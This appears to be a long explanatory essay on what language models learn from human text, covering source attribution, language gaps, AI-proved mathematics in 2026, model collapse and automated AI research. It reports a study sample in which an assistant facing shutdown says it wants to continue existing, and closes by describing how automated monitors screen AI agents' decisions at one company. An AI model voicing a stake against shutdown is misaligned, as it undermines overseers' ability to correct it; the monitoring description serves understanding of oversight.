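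A model is accurate on subjects many people have written about and vague or wrong on the rest. The writer Ted Chiang's comparison of chatbots to a blurry JPEG of the web misses this unevenness, because JPEG compression discards fine detail in much the same way across the whole image. The word "distillation" is also slightly misleading. It suggests that what gets left behind has little value, like the mostly water left over from distilling wine, but training also leaves behind valuable knowledge, such as the work of a little-cited scientist.

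### Tracing an answer back to its sources

A model's weights don't record which text contributed what, so a chatbot answering from memory can't look up where it learned something. Researchers who have both the weights and the training text can partly trace what a model learned back to its sources. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this for models of up to 52 billion weights. Their method estimates how much one more copy of a passage in the training data would have raised or lowered the probability of a given answer.

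The answers examined drew on many passages rather than a handful that the model had copied. In one answer, an assistant facing shutdown said it would like to continue existing. The most influential passages for a small model mostly shared that answer's wording, while those for the largest model shared its theme, with stories about survival and about machines with human feelings. Passages that stated two key phrases in the opposite order had almost no influence, which may be part of why models find the backward Oasis question hard.

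In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues used similar methods to search five million training documents for those that most influenced a model's answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems. The most influential documents often contained the answer to a factual question, but usually not the answer to a mathematics problem. Different factual questions depended on different documents, while the same documents helped with many mathematics problems of the same type because they showed how to solve them.

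A writer who wants a share of the proceeds might be able to show that a model's answer depends on their page if they published an unusual fact. Someone who wrote one of a thousand clear explanations of long division probably couldn't, although together those explanations may have contributed more to the model.

Outsiders can rarely examine everything a model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models that anyone can download, and none came with a full account of its training data. Some developers do release this data, such as a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code. Researchers without the data can still learn something about how models are related by comparing their mistakes. Li counts how often two models give the same wrong answer about an obscure fact, which helps to tell closely related models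 from independent ones.

### Whose knowledge

Training mostly preserves what people wrote often, so what a model learns depends on who writes and in which language. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that a vocabulary contains discoveries. Few people could invent number words, but anyone who learns a language that has them can use them. People without them struggle with exact quantities even if they live in a society that counts. Lupyan and colleagues think a model acquires thousands of such ideas when it learns to predict text. If so, it would acquire them mainly from the languages with the most text.

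Developers now train models on many languages. The French company Mistral trained its newest large model on more than 160, including every official language of the European Union, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The world has about 7,000 living languages, but most people speak at least one of the 160 biggest. The number of languages doesn't show how much training text there was in each.

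DeepSeek's scores give some idea of how having less text in a language affects ability. V4.1-Flash solved 93.0% of the school maths problems in English and 80.2% of a set that people had translated into ten other languages. The arithmetic is the same, so either the method or the understanding of the question carries over imperfectly. V4-Flash, which is smaller, lost only five points, so the loss depends on how developers build a model and isn't an unavoidable result of having less text.

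Local knowledge is harder to test. V4-Pro scored 90.3% on an exam that people translated from English into other languages, but 51.1% on MultiLoKo, whose questions cover things that matter locally to speakers of 31 languages. Most of the 39-point gap probably comes from the format and the difficulty of recalling specific facts, rather than from cultural bias. The translated exam is multiple choice and MultiLoKo is not, and V4-Pro scored only 55.2% on short factual questions in English. DeepSeek's developers enlarged their multilingual corpus, with the stated aim of capturing rarer knowledge from different cultures.

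Within a single language, too, a model's knowledge is skewed towards what people chose to discuss, as human reputations are. Li and colleagues asked models about scientists the researchers knew. The models usually recognised those whose work had a broad impact, but often failed to recognise others with similar citation counts spread over many minor papers.

### What never entered the record

All the percentages so far compare a model with its training text, which contains only some of what people know. A plasterer can tell from the drag of the trowel when a wall is ready for its last smoothing. The timing depends on the damp in the room, the age of the wall and the brand of plaster. A manual may say "when firm but not dry", but the plasterer learned what that means by getting it wrong on several walls. Nobody can say what fraction of human knowledge is of this kind, because counting it would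 require writing it down.

Text contains more perceptual and practical knowledge than many philosophers and psychologists expected. Lupyan and colleagues point to evidence that models learn how perceptions relate to each other and which events cause which, though researchers had thought neither could be learned from reading alone. People write so much about what they see and do that a model good at predicting text can reconstruct many of these relationships. A model could therefore plausibly give a plasterer's apprentice sound advice, but text does not let it feel the trowel drag or practice correcting itself when it presses too hard.

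Other knowledge is recorded but not publicly available. Hospitals keep patient records private, and companies do the same with internal documents, which is why DeepSeek could use its own documents as a test. Some people choose to withhold their knowledge. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds Māori speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

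Developers are now trying to record skills that nobody has written down. DeepSeek encourages its employees and some outside partners to use its newest model in their daily work and, if they are willing, to send back records of those sessions. Its engineers then build imitations of the business software these people use, reproduce the cases in which the model failed, and use them as practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A model can learn some of an accountant's routine this way without anyone writing a manual. So far this works best for jobs done on a computer, where every step already leaves a record.

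### Search reopens the link

A model doesn't need to hold a fact that it can look up. Li cites a 2023 study by Alex Mallen and colleagues, in which models failed on little-known facts from memory but succeeded when they could consult a text containing the answer. A model's weights lose information about sources, but a model that searches can name the page it used, and a reader can check it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can take in up to a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words, so a hospital or law firm could give it a large set of private files without training it on them.

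The lookup table inside V4.1-Flash sounds similar but works differently. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes the design, which stores common patterns in a table so that the rest of the network has less to memorise. Short runs of words point directly to the right entry. Developers fill the table during training, and it then stays as fixed as the other weights, so it contains nothing more recent or more private than they do.

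Search also depends on a person or program noticing that a fact is missing. When Li asked GPT-5 to write questions of varying difficulty, about 82% of them fell in the two easiest tiers, whatever level he requested. A model may not search for a subject it has never encountered. And a search engine cannot find what the plasterer knows unless somebody has described or filmed it.

For most questions, the model needs an outside record rather than a living person. A copy of Wikipedia saved on the same drive as the weights would supply a university's founding year as reliably as the live site, which supports the standalone view. The copy is less useful for finding out whether a clinic is open this afternoon, or whether a drug the clinic prescribed last month is still on sale. For that, the model depends on whoever updates the page.

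## Whether models can go beyond what people have written

Mathematics is a good place to test whether models add anything to the human record, because a search engine can't supply a proof that nobody has written. In 2026, AI systems proved many results that people had failed to prove.

New knowledge comes in at least three kinds. One is connecting existing ideas that nobody has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described fish oil as thinning the blood, while others, which never cited them, linked thick blood to Raynaud's disease, a disorder in which the fingers turn cold and white. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial three years later supported the idea for one form of the disease. Another kind is solving a problem someone else posed, as Grigori Perelman did when he proved Henri Poincaré's conjecture about three-dimensional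 spheres. A third is posing a new problem or inventing a concept, as Poincaré did when he raised that question in 1904.

The kinds overlap, since most solutions to hard problems also join old ideas, but the evidence about models is very different for each.

### What AI systems proved in 2026

In June, the best model solved six or seven of the ten research problems in a test called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours.

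On 6 October, OpenAI published 372 more results from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 open problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Only 78 were counterexamples. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They estimate that the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

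OpenAI said that almost every math result came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Outsiders can check the proofs, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so they can't check how many hints the other prompts contained.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note proving the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had worked with Claude, and the formal proof he published the same day runs to 17 million lines (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). Three days later, Anthropic released a proof of another old problem, which computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous question in their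 field (Herbst, 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*).

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years earlier people were mocking the leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In the middle of 2025 the news was that they had matched the world's best school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months, which djbinder considers without precedent in the history of science.

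Companies have good reason to aim at famous problems, so these successes are probably weak evidence of how a model would do on an obscure question that matters to a few specialists.

### A trick from somebody else's paper

Some of OpenAI's October results clearly combine known ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer observed that most mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse. One of his is to replace a curved space with an object from the study of systems that evolve over long periods. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert then extended. He found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his view, "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative.

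If mathematicians each have a few tricks, a model trained on nearly all of their work has thousands, and it can try each one on problems its inventor never looked at. Many open problems may have remained unsolved because nobody happened to know the two distant fields needed to solve them. Heylighen hoped a learning web would combine knowledge in this way when it connected the dog, the mirror and the licking, but a language model makes the connections within a single system.

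Some solutions that models find may be only a small step beyond existing work. Verdugo (2026) got the proof in *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids* from a conversation with ChatGPT-6 Astra on 15 September. The conjecture concerns choosing among options that arrive one at a time, as when an employer must accept or reject each applicant before seeing the next. Two days later, Verdugo found that another team had just posted the same result with essentially the same proof. When two groups reach the same proof within days, the pieces were probably already in the literature.

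### Two problems that a crowd had tried

Two of the problems OpenAI settled on 24 November are relevant to the global brain idea because people had already tried to solve them together online. Between 2009 and 2021 mathematicians ran 16 Polymath projects, online collaborations in which anyone could work on a hard problem. Gil Kalai led one in 2010 on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and another in 2015–16 on the sunflower conjecture, but neither project solved its problem. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that OpenAI's papers disproved the first conjecture and proved the second.

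The Hirsch conjecture is about how many edges you need to follow to get from one corner of a flat-faced solid to another. Getting between opposite corners of a cube takes three steps, which is its six faces minus its three dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that this difference is always enough, but in 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5% more. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial, a formula such as the number of faces squared times the number of dimensions, always gives enough steps. OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial does. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that most people in the field would not have bet either way beforehand.

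The counterexamples have far too many dimensions to come up in practice. Huiberts cites an AI's estimate that the smallest has a number of dimensions written as 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros. But the result matters for the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as how many loaves of each kind a bakery should make with its flour and oven time. The textbook version moves from corner to corner of a shape, so it can't be quick if the path is very long. Huiberts and her colleagues had already shown that a version that first shifts the limits slightly does run in polynomial time. She combined the machine's discovery with this earlier result to conclude that shifting the limits provably speeds up the method.

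The same release contained an algorithm for such planning problems whose number of steps does not grow with the number of digits in the data. Whether such an algorithm exists was the other big open question in Huiberts's field.

Polymath is close to Heylighen's picture of collective intelligence, since strangers built on each other's work on a shared page. Comparing it with the model is unfair to the volunteers, who had to fit the project around their jobs. The model could also learn from a major advance on the sunflower problem that four researchers made in 2019, after Kalai's project had ended. Even so, a single system settled two questions that an open network of experts had tried and failed to answer, which is evidence against Heylighen's second claim, that the gap between one AI and the collective will not shrink.

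### One proof taken apart

OpenAI's six papers dated 4 December disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and they show fairly clearly what a model takes from existing written work.

Two numbers fix a position on an ordinary sphere, and four fix a position on a small patch of the four-dimensional sphere. Mathematicians have two standards for calling another space the same as the four-dimensional sphere. The topological standard requires a matching between the points of the two spaces that is continuous in both directions, so that nearby points stay near. The stricter, smooth standard also requires that the matching have no kinks or infinitely steep places in either direction.

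GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates the difference with the rule that sends each number x to its cube. The rule is smooth, and taking cube roots undoes it. But the cube root gets steeper near zero. Its slope is about 33 at 0.001 and about 3,300 at one millionth, and it has no finite slope at zero. So this matching meets the loose standard but not the strict one.

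But one matching that isn't smooth doesn't rule out another that is. For example, matching each number with itself is smooth. To refute the conjecture, someone would have to find a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously, and prove that none of the infinitely many possible matchings between them is smooth.

People had settled the neighbouring cases of the Poincaré conjecture. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) credits Stephen Smale with dimensions five and up in 1961, Michael Freedman with the topological question in dimension four in 1982, and Perelman with dimension three. Their methods did not settle the smooth question in dimension four. 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) explains that the cutting and regluing used in higher dimensions runs into surfaces that cross each other and can't be pulled apart, and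 that the methods for dimension three don't carry over either.

Freedman's theorem guarantees a continuous matching with the sphere for any space that passes a cruder test, called having the homotopy type of a sphere. To find a counterexample, the model therefore had to build spaces that pass this test and then rule out every smooth matching.

For the second step it used invariants, which are quantities that must agree whenever two spaces are smoothly the same. Counting bricks, for example, can show that two piles aren't rearrangements of each other without anyone trying the rearrangements. The invariant in the lead paper comes from Khovanov homology, a tool people developed to tell knots apart. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, the paper builds surfaces out of pairs of parallel doughnut shapes facing opposite ways, and proves that these surfaces are independent in a structure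 derived from that homology. This result distinguishes the new spaces from the standard sphere.

OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. This proof reaches the same conclusion by a different method, counting solutions of equations from gauge theory, a subject that began in physics. The checker accepted it with no gaps.

| Part of the disproof | Where it came from |
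|---|---|
| The question | Poincaré and later mathematicians |
| The two standards of sameness | The human record |
| The continuous matching with the sphere | Freedman's theorem of 1982 |
| Khovanov homology and gauge theory | The human record |
| The particular spaces | The model |
| The proof that no smooth matching exists | The model |
| The check | Lean, which people wrote |

Most rows in the table are credited to people, but the same would be true of a table for Perelman's proof, which relied on a method that Richard Hamilton had spent years developing. A mathematician who used Freedman's theorem and Khovanov homology to find the first exotic sphere would get credit for the discovery. By that standard the model made a discovery, even though it relied on what people had already written at nearly every step.

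### The elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at a new solution, x = 1.29, y = 0.383, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many. Every solution in whole numbers or fractions comes from that one starting point, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on. Nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

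People took 18 years, from 2006 to 2024, to raise the record rank of an elliptic curve from 28 to 29, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. In the summer of 2026, Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31. The search took days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. In October the mathematicians Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, which theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on Mathstodon.

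Elkies had also set the record of 28 in 2006. The curves are new, and the equation of the latest one contains a number with more than 100 digits that no one had written before. But people had set the goal and searched for years before AI was used, and Claude's clearest contribution was speed.

The result also settles less than finding an exotic four-dimensional sphere would. One such sphere would refute the conjecture that none exist, but an elliptic curve of rank 32, or even 50, doesn't show whether there is a highest possible rank. Answering that would take an argument about all elliptic curves, which a search can't provide.

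High-rank curves are easy to check, however. The page for the new record, *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), lists 32 starting points with coordinates dozens of digits long. Anyone can put the points into the equation and confirm with a short calculation that none of them follows from the others.

### Why mathematics suits models

A proof checker checks whether a proof is correct, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game, so developers can use the result as a reward without relying on human judgment. AlphaProof learned this way from far more proofs than people could have graded.

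Fast checking also makes a high failure rate acceptable. In October OpenAI's model produced nothing publishable on about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems. If it had given a plausible but wrong proof for each of these, and a specialist had needed a week to find each mistake, the work would have taken one person about 70 years, whereas a computer can reject the proofs overnight.

The checker can't be the whole explanation, since only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. For the others, the model wrote its argument in ordinary mathematical prose and presumably had to judge for itself whether it held. OpenAI had withdrawn only three by 10 October, which suggests that some skill at judging formal proofs carries over to informal ones. The two kinds are still similar, though, because the steps of an ordinary proof are also either right or wrong.

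People supplied much of what the checker relies on, including the questions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a list of the problems that Paul Erdős left behind, some of them so unclear that Bloom had to work out a sensible version. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 entries on the list changed from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine (2026) noted that some of these problems had been solved years earlier. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it adds nothing new, whether a person or a model does it.

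Somebody also has to translate each question into Lean. Left to Solve, a website that offers open problems to anyone's AI agent and uses a proof checker to decide which solutions count, lists 57,410 problems, of which 1,939 already have a Lean statement. The translation can go wrong. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator forgets the words "greater than 2", the number 2 refutes the statement, and the checker will correctly accept the refutation because it checks proofs only against the statement it is given. This is why the first item in Go Check Yourself's audit of the Poincaré result is whether the Lean statement matches the conjecture. Models can also do the translating, but a reader who wants to be sure what the machine proved has to understand the statement.

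Lean proofs also depend on shared libraries of definitions and earlier theorems, which volunteers have built over many years. A model can start from a library's definition of a smooth space, as a student starts from the definition in a textbook.

Where people and models work together, it may be impossible to say who contributed what. Chiou's *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem* describes a race in which amateurs and professionals found all 25,000 cases of one problem about the symmetries of equations. Epoch AI, which runs a benchmark of unsolved problems, counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It refused to count one result after a co-author said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and machine reasoning.

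### New questions and new concepts

There is much less evidence that models can achieve the remaining kind of novelty, posing problems and inventing concepts. People chose all the famous problems of 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, written before the autumn, noted that even the best AI results so far had applied known techniques, and that building a new theory from scratch to solve a problem would be a significant step.

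It is hard to say whether that step has come. A proof of 17 million lines contains a huge number of smaller statements that nobody had asked about, and one of the December papers is about ways of gluing four-dimensional spaces together. Some of this may turn out to be new theory. Mathematicians usually recognise a concept as important when others start using it to prove new results. That takes years, and by early December only a few weeks had passed.

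In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), the mathematician David Bessis gives a reason to think that counting theorems understates the importance of concepts. He says one of his best theorems was shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries were right, and the achievement was choosing the definitions. He also quotes the geometer Bill Thurston, who said the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

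A proof checker can confirm that a definition makes sense but not that it is useful, so it can't reward a model for inventing useful ones. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) comes closer to a machine judgement of importance by having several language models compare problems in pairs. OpenAI's October release addressed 90 of the 500. But the models' judgements draw largely on what mathematicians have written about these problems, so the rankings are better evidence of what mathematicians already value than of where a new subject might begin.

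Students at the California Institute of Technology ran into the same difficulty when they planned a contest to solve open problems with AI in 40 hours. After thousands of people signed a letter against it, they changed the aim to finding new proofs of old results, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts. One candidate is a result whose 1963 proof ran to more than 250 pages and filled an issue of a journal. A shorter proof that people could follow would be a contribution, and only readers could judge whether a contestant had produced one.

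### Where the answer takes years

Suppose a new drug cuts the share of patients who die within five years from 10% to 8%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference needs about 3,200 patients in each group, followed for five years. A model learning from such trials would get one noisy yes-or-no result from each, while a proof checker could check millions of proofs in the same time.

Models can still connect ideas in medicine. Swanson looked for two sets of papers that shared a term but never cited each other, an ideal task for a model trained on both. But he needed doctors and patients to test the links he found, and a model that suggests a thousand links in an afternoon would leave them with a thousand trials to run. Most of the suggestions would probably be wrong, just as most of the October attempts failed, and no program can identify the wrong ones overnight.

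Sometimes laboratories have already done the slow experimental work. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over fifty years. It can predict the shape of a protein that nobody has examined, which is new knowledge, and researchers could test its predictions against structures they had measured but not yet published. Few questions in medicine have such a large set of known answers.

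Running experiments also takes know-how that rarely gets written down. Papers describe the experiment that worked but usually leave out how the researchers knew to try it. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026), a pure mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to scientists in other fields, writes that the intuition biologists use to set up a new experiment feels like witchcraft to him. He suspects that his own way of connecting abstract objects looks like magic to them.

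Social science has difficulties besides waiting. A city that raises its minimum wage has no copy of itself that didn't, so economists compare it with other cities and argue about whether the comparison is fair. By the time they agree, jobs and prices have changed. Unlike atoms and prime numbers, people may also behave differently once they have read the findings.

Machine-learning research lies between these fields and mathematics, because an experiment takes hours and a computer can run it. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a test with 25 research challenges in which AI agents had 12 hours and powerful chips, and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell short of the target. Models already do part of the research at AI companies, so a general lack of technical skill does not explain the result. Choosing what to measure may be the harder part,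 as it was for Silver and Sutton's fitness tracker, though one test with a time limit is weak evidence.

### What is left of the two claims

The 2026 results refute the claim that models only pass on what people already know, since nobody had known that the Riemann hypothesis was true or that exotic four-dimensional spheres existed. Shalizi and Farrell's comparison of models to oral poets is a better account, and perhaps a fair description of what happened, because a singer who recombines stock phrases can produce a line nobody has heard. But if recombining known patterns can settle questions that defeated generations of mathematicians, being able only to recombine restricts models very little, and recombining may also describe much of what mathematicians do.

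Proponents of the cultural-technology view can still make a narrower claim, that models answer questions and people ask them. This fits the evidence so far but could soon prove false, since two years earlier they could have said that models solve exercises and mathematicians prove theorems. Performance on Yiu and colleagues' teapot problems changed in a similar way, with the newest model of 2023 already solving most of those the oldest could not.

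Heylighen's first claim, that a closed system will not become superhuman, doesn't hold in mathematics as he stated it. An agent that works for three hours from one prompt is about as closed as a useful system gets, and such agents now find proofs that the best mathematicians could not. Heylighen could answer, as he did about Watson, that the system's contact with the outside world took place earlier. That is true, but it concedes that a system can keep producing results after the contact stops.

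Heylighen's argument holds up better for knowledge about the physical and social world, which is where he took his examples from. Reasoning alone cannot show in advance whether a drug will cut deaths from 10% to 8%, because the answer depends on facts about human bodies that nobody has recorded. Somebody or something has to give patients the drug and count the deaths. At present people do this, but a hospital system that enrolled patients, adjusted doses and recorded outcomes by itself would also have the contact with the world that Heylighen's argument requires.

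## Whether trained models still need people

A trained model can still answer questions after everyone whose writing it learned from has died, as long as somebody keeps its computer running. So far, improving or updating a model has always required living people. They write the text that the next model will learn from, grade work that no computer can check, and choose which experiments to run. They also operate the power stations and chip factories. Machines are much closer to taking over some of these jobs than others.

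### Models that learn from models

Developers collect training text from the web, which now contains a great deal of writing by models. When researchers train a series of models, each on the output of the one before, the later ones often get worse, a problem called model collapse. Developers may therefore still need people to write new text.

A bell curve is a simple enough model to follow by hand. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people and fits a curve to them. The curve is defined by the average height and the variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. They then discard the measurements, draw 100 heights at random from the curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat. Each batch's heights lie slightly closer to their own average than to the previous curve's, so each new curve's variance is on average 1% smaller than the last, or 1/n smaller for batches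 of n heights. The expected variance halves after 69 rounds, since 0.99^69 ≈ 0.5, and falls to a tenth after 230. Heights that typically differed from the average by 7 cm at the start would then differ by about 2 cm.

Statisticians correct this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they calculate the variance. The expected variance then stays the same from round to round. Even so, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance in any one run goes to zero. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. If a number is repeatedly multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances, the average over many attempts never changes. But one of each leaves only 0.75 of the original, and ten of each leaves 0.056. The average stays the same because a few attempts grow large enough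 to offset the many that shrink. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs matter, rather than the average, because a developer trains only one line of models.

When each model is trained only on text written by the one before it, rare facts tend to disappear first. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and a model writes a thousand sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model can learn that the disease exists.

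Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model from Meta, with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. They then had the model write continuations of the articles, trained the next generation on those alone, and repeated the process, which raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. Perplexity rose much less when each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles.

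In the harsher version of that test, each generation's output replaced everything that came before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, thought it more realistic that old text stays on the web as new text is added. They trained small models on short children's stories and had each one write the same number of new stories. When the new stories replaced the old ones, errors rose with each round, and by the eighth a model was writing about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones, errors stayed level or fell. Having more data explained only part of the improvement, because models trained on an equally large set of only model-written stories still got worse, though more slowly.

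In a much simpler kind of model, the total error stays limited if each new batch of output is added to the existing training data. Each batch adds some random error, but by the tenth round the newest batch is only a tenth of the data, so its error counts for a tenth, or a hundredth once squared. The total squared error is then at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, times the squared error of a model trained on the real data alone. That sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, found the same limit in a much wider family of statistical models.

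| Training data in each round | Squared error after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest batch of model output | 10 times the first model's | 100 times |
| Only model output, in ever larger amounts | 2.9 times | 5.2 times |
| The real data plus all model output so far | at most 1.55 times | at most 1.63 times |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so the fixed body of good text that stopped the decline did not have to come from people. Model collapse is therefore a weaker reason for developers to need new human writing than it first appeared, because they only have to keep the human writing that already exists.

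The results are less reassuring for rare features. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates faces, keeping the real photographs slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Later models still produced both men and women, but no longer produced details such as glasses.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) found eight definitions in the literature. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), they include a sudden drop in quality, errors that grow without limit, a loss of variety, and invented material that the real data would never contain. If collapse means errors that grow without limit, training on the growing pile avoids it, even though real data makes up only 1% of the pile after 100 rounds.

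*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) applies a stricter standard, which is whether more data keeps improving a model. Even a small proportion of poor synthetic data is enough to stop the improvement, because its errors are systematic rather than random. If 1% of the rows in a table of heights come from a faulty program that adds 10 cm, the average will be a millimetre too high however long the table gets. Developers therefore have good reason to filter the data they collect, and some reason to prefer text from before 2022.

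A model can even learn entirely from other models if one of them has a good source of data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on each other's output. A model collapses if and only if errors can reach it from some model without a stable source of data, so it can avoid collapse without seeing any real data itself. Like Heylighen's network, such a network needs regular correction, but the theory does not require the correction to come from a person.

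### Answers that a computer has checked

Developers rarely train a model on everything it writes. They prefer to keep the output that passes some check, so even a model that usually fails can supply correct training examples. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem one time in ten. Its developers have it try each problem 20 times and keep the programs that pass the tests. The chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so the next model can learn from correct solutions to about 88% of the problems.

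The tests give the model information it didn't have, whereas nothing corrected the bell curve. AlphaProof produced most of its training proofs in this way. Sometimes all 20 attempts at a problem fail, and a program can pass its tests for the wrong reason. But where good automatic checks exist, developers already have a substitute for new human examples, and models can also propose the problems.

Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one. This saves much of the cost of working out the answers, but the developer relies on another company's work. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use that output to build competing models. DeepSeek's defenders could reply that OpenAI didn't ask permission from most of the people whose writing it trained on.

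Neither method helps with events after the stronger model's training ended, or with facts that no program can check. For example, a model can't work out who won last week's election by trying 20 times.

### People paid to write and grade

Most professional work has no equivalent of a proof checker, so developers pay lawyers, for example, to judge whether a contract is good. A lawyer might write a practice case and list what a good answer must contain, such as noticing that the contract has no end date. Another model can then grade thousands of attempts against her list, far more than she could mark herself in the same time.

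Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train AI models, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. That is more than $500 million a year, and Mercor has several competitors. It has over 30,000 contractors, who earn an average of about $50 each per day, so most of them must be working part-time.

This spending is good evidence that developers still need living experts, but weaker evidence of how long they will, because once a model learns a skill, every copy has it. An accountant who teaches a model to prepare tax returns can't sell that lesson to the same developer again. But tax law changes every year, and somebody has to notice when last year's answer has become wrong. Demand may therefore shift from what experts have learned over a career to what they have seen recently.

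### Who does the research on the next model

AI companies would most like to automate their own research, because progress there speeds up everything else. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that companies publish how much of this research AI does, how well people oversee it and how they allocate their computing power. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August.

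Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in July, up from under 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Leading" means roughly that the AI does most of the work from general instructions while a person supervises. To calculate the share, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July internal records into categories. Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude was at least an equal collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it with full autonomy.

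Claude grading Claude is a weakness, since both copies may share the same idea of what leading a project involves. The fast rise since February is harder to dismiss, provided the company graded both months the same way.

People directly supervise very little of what Anthropic's agents do. According to IT之家, the agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. Another system picks out about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review and sends roughly 50 of the most worrying to people. The remaining human work is therefore mostly deciding what to do next and handling the few cases the software flags as serious.

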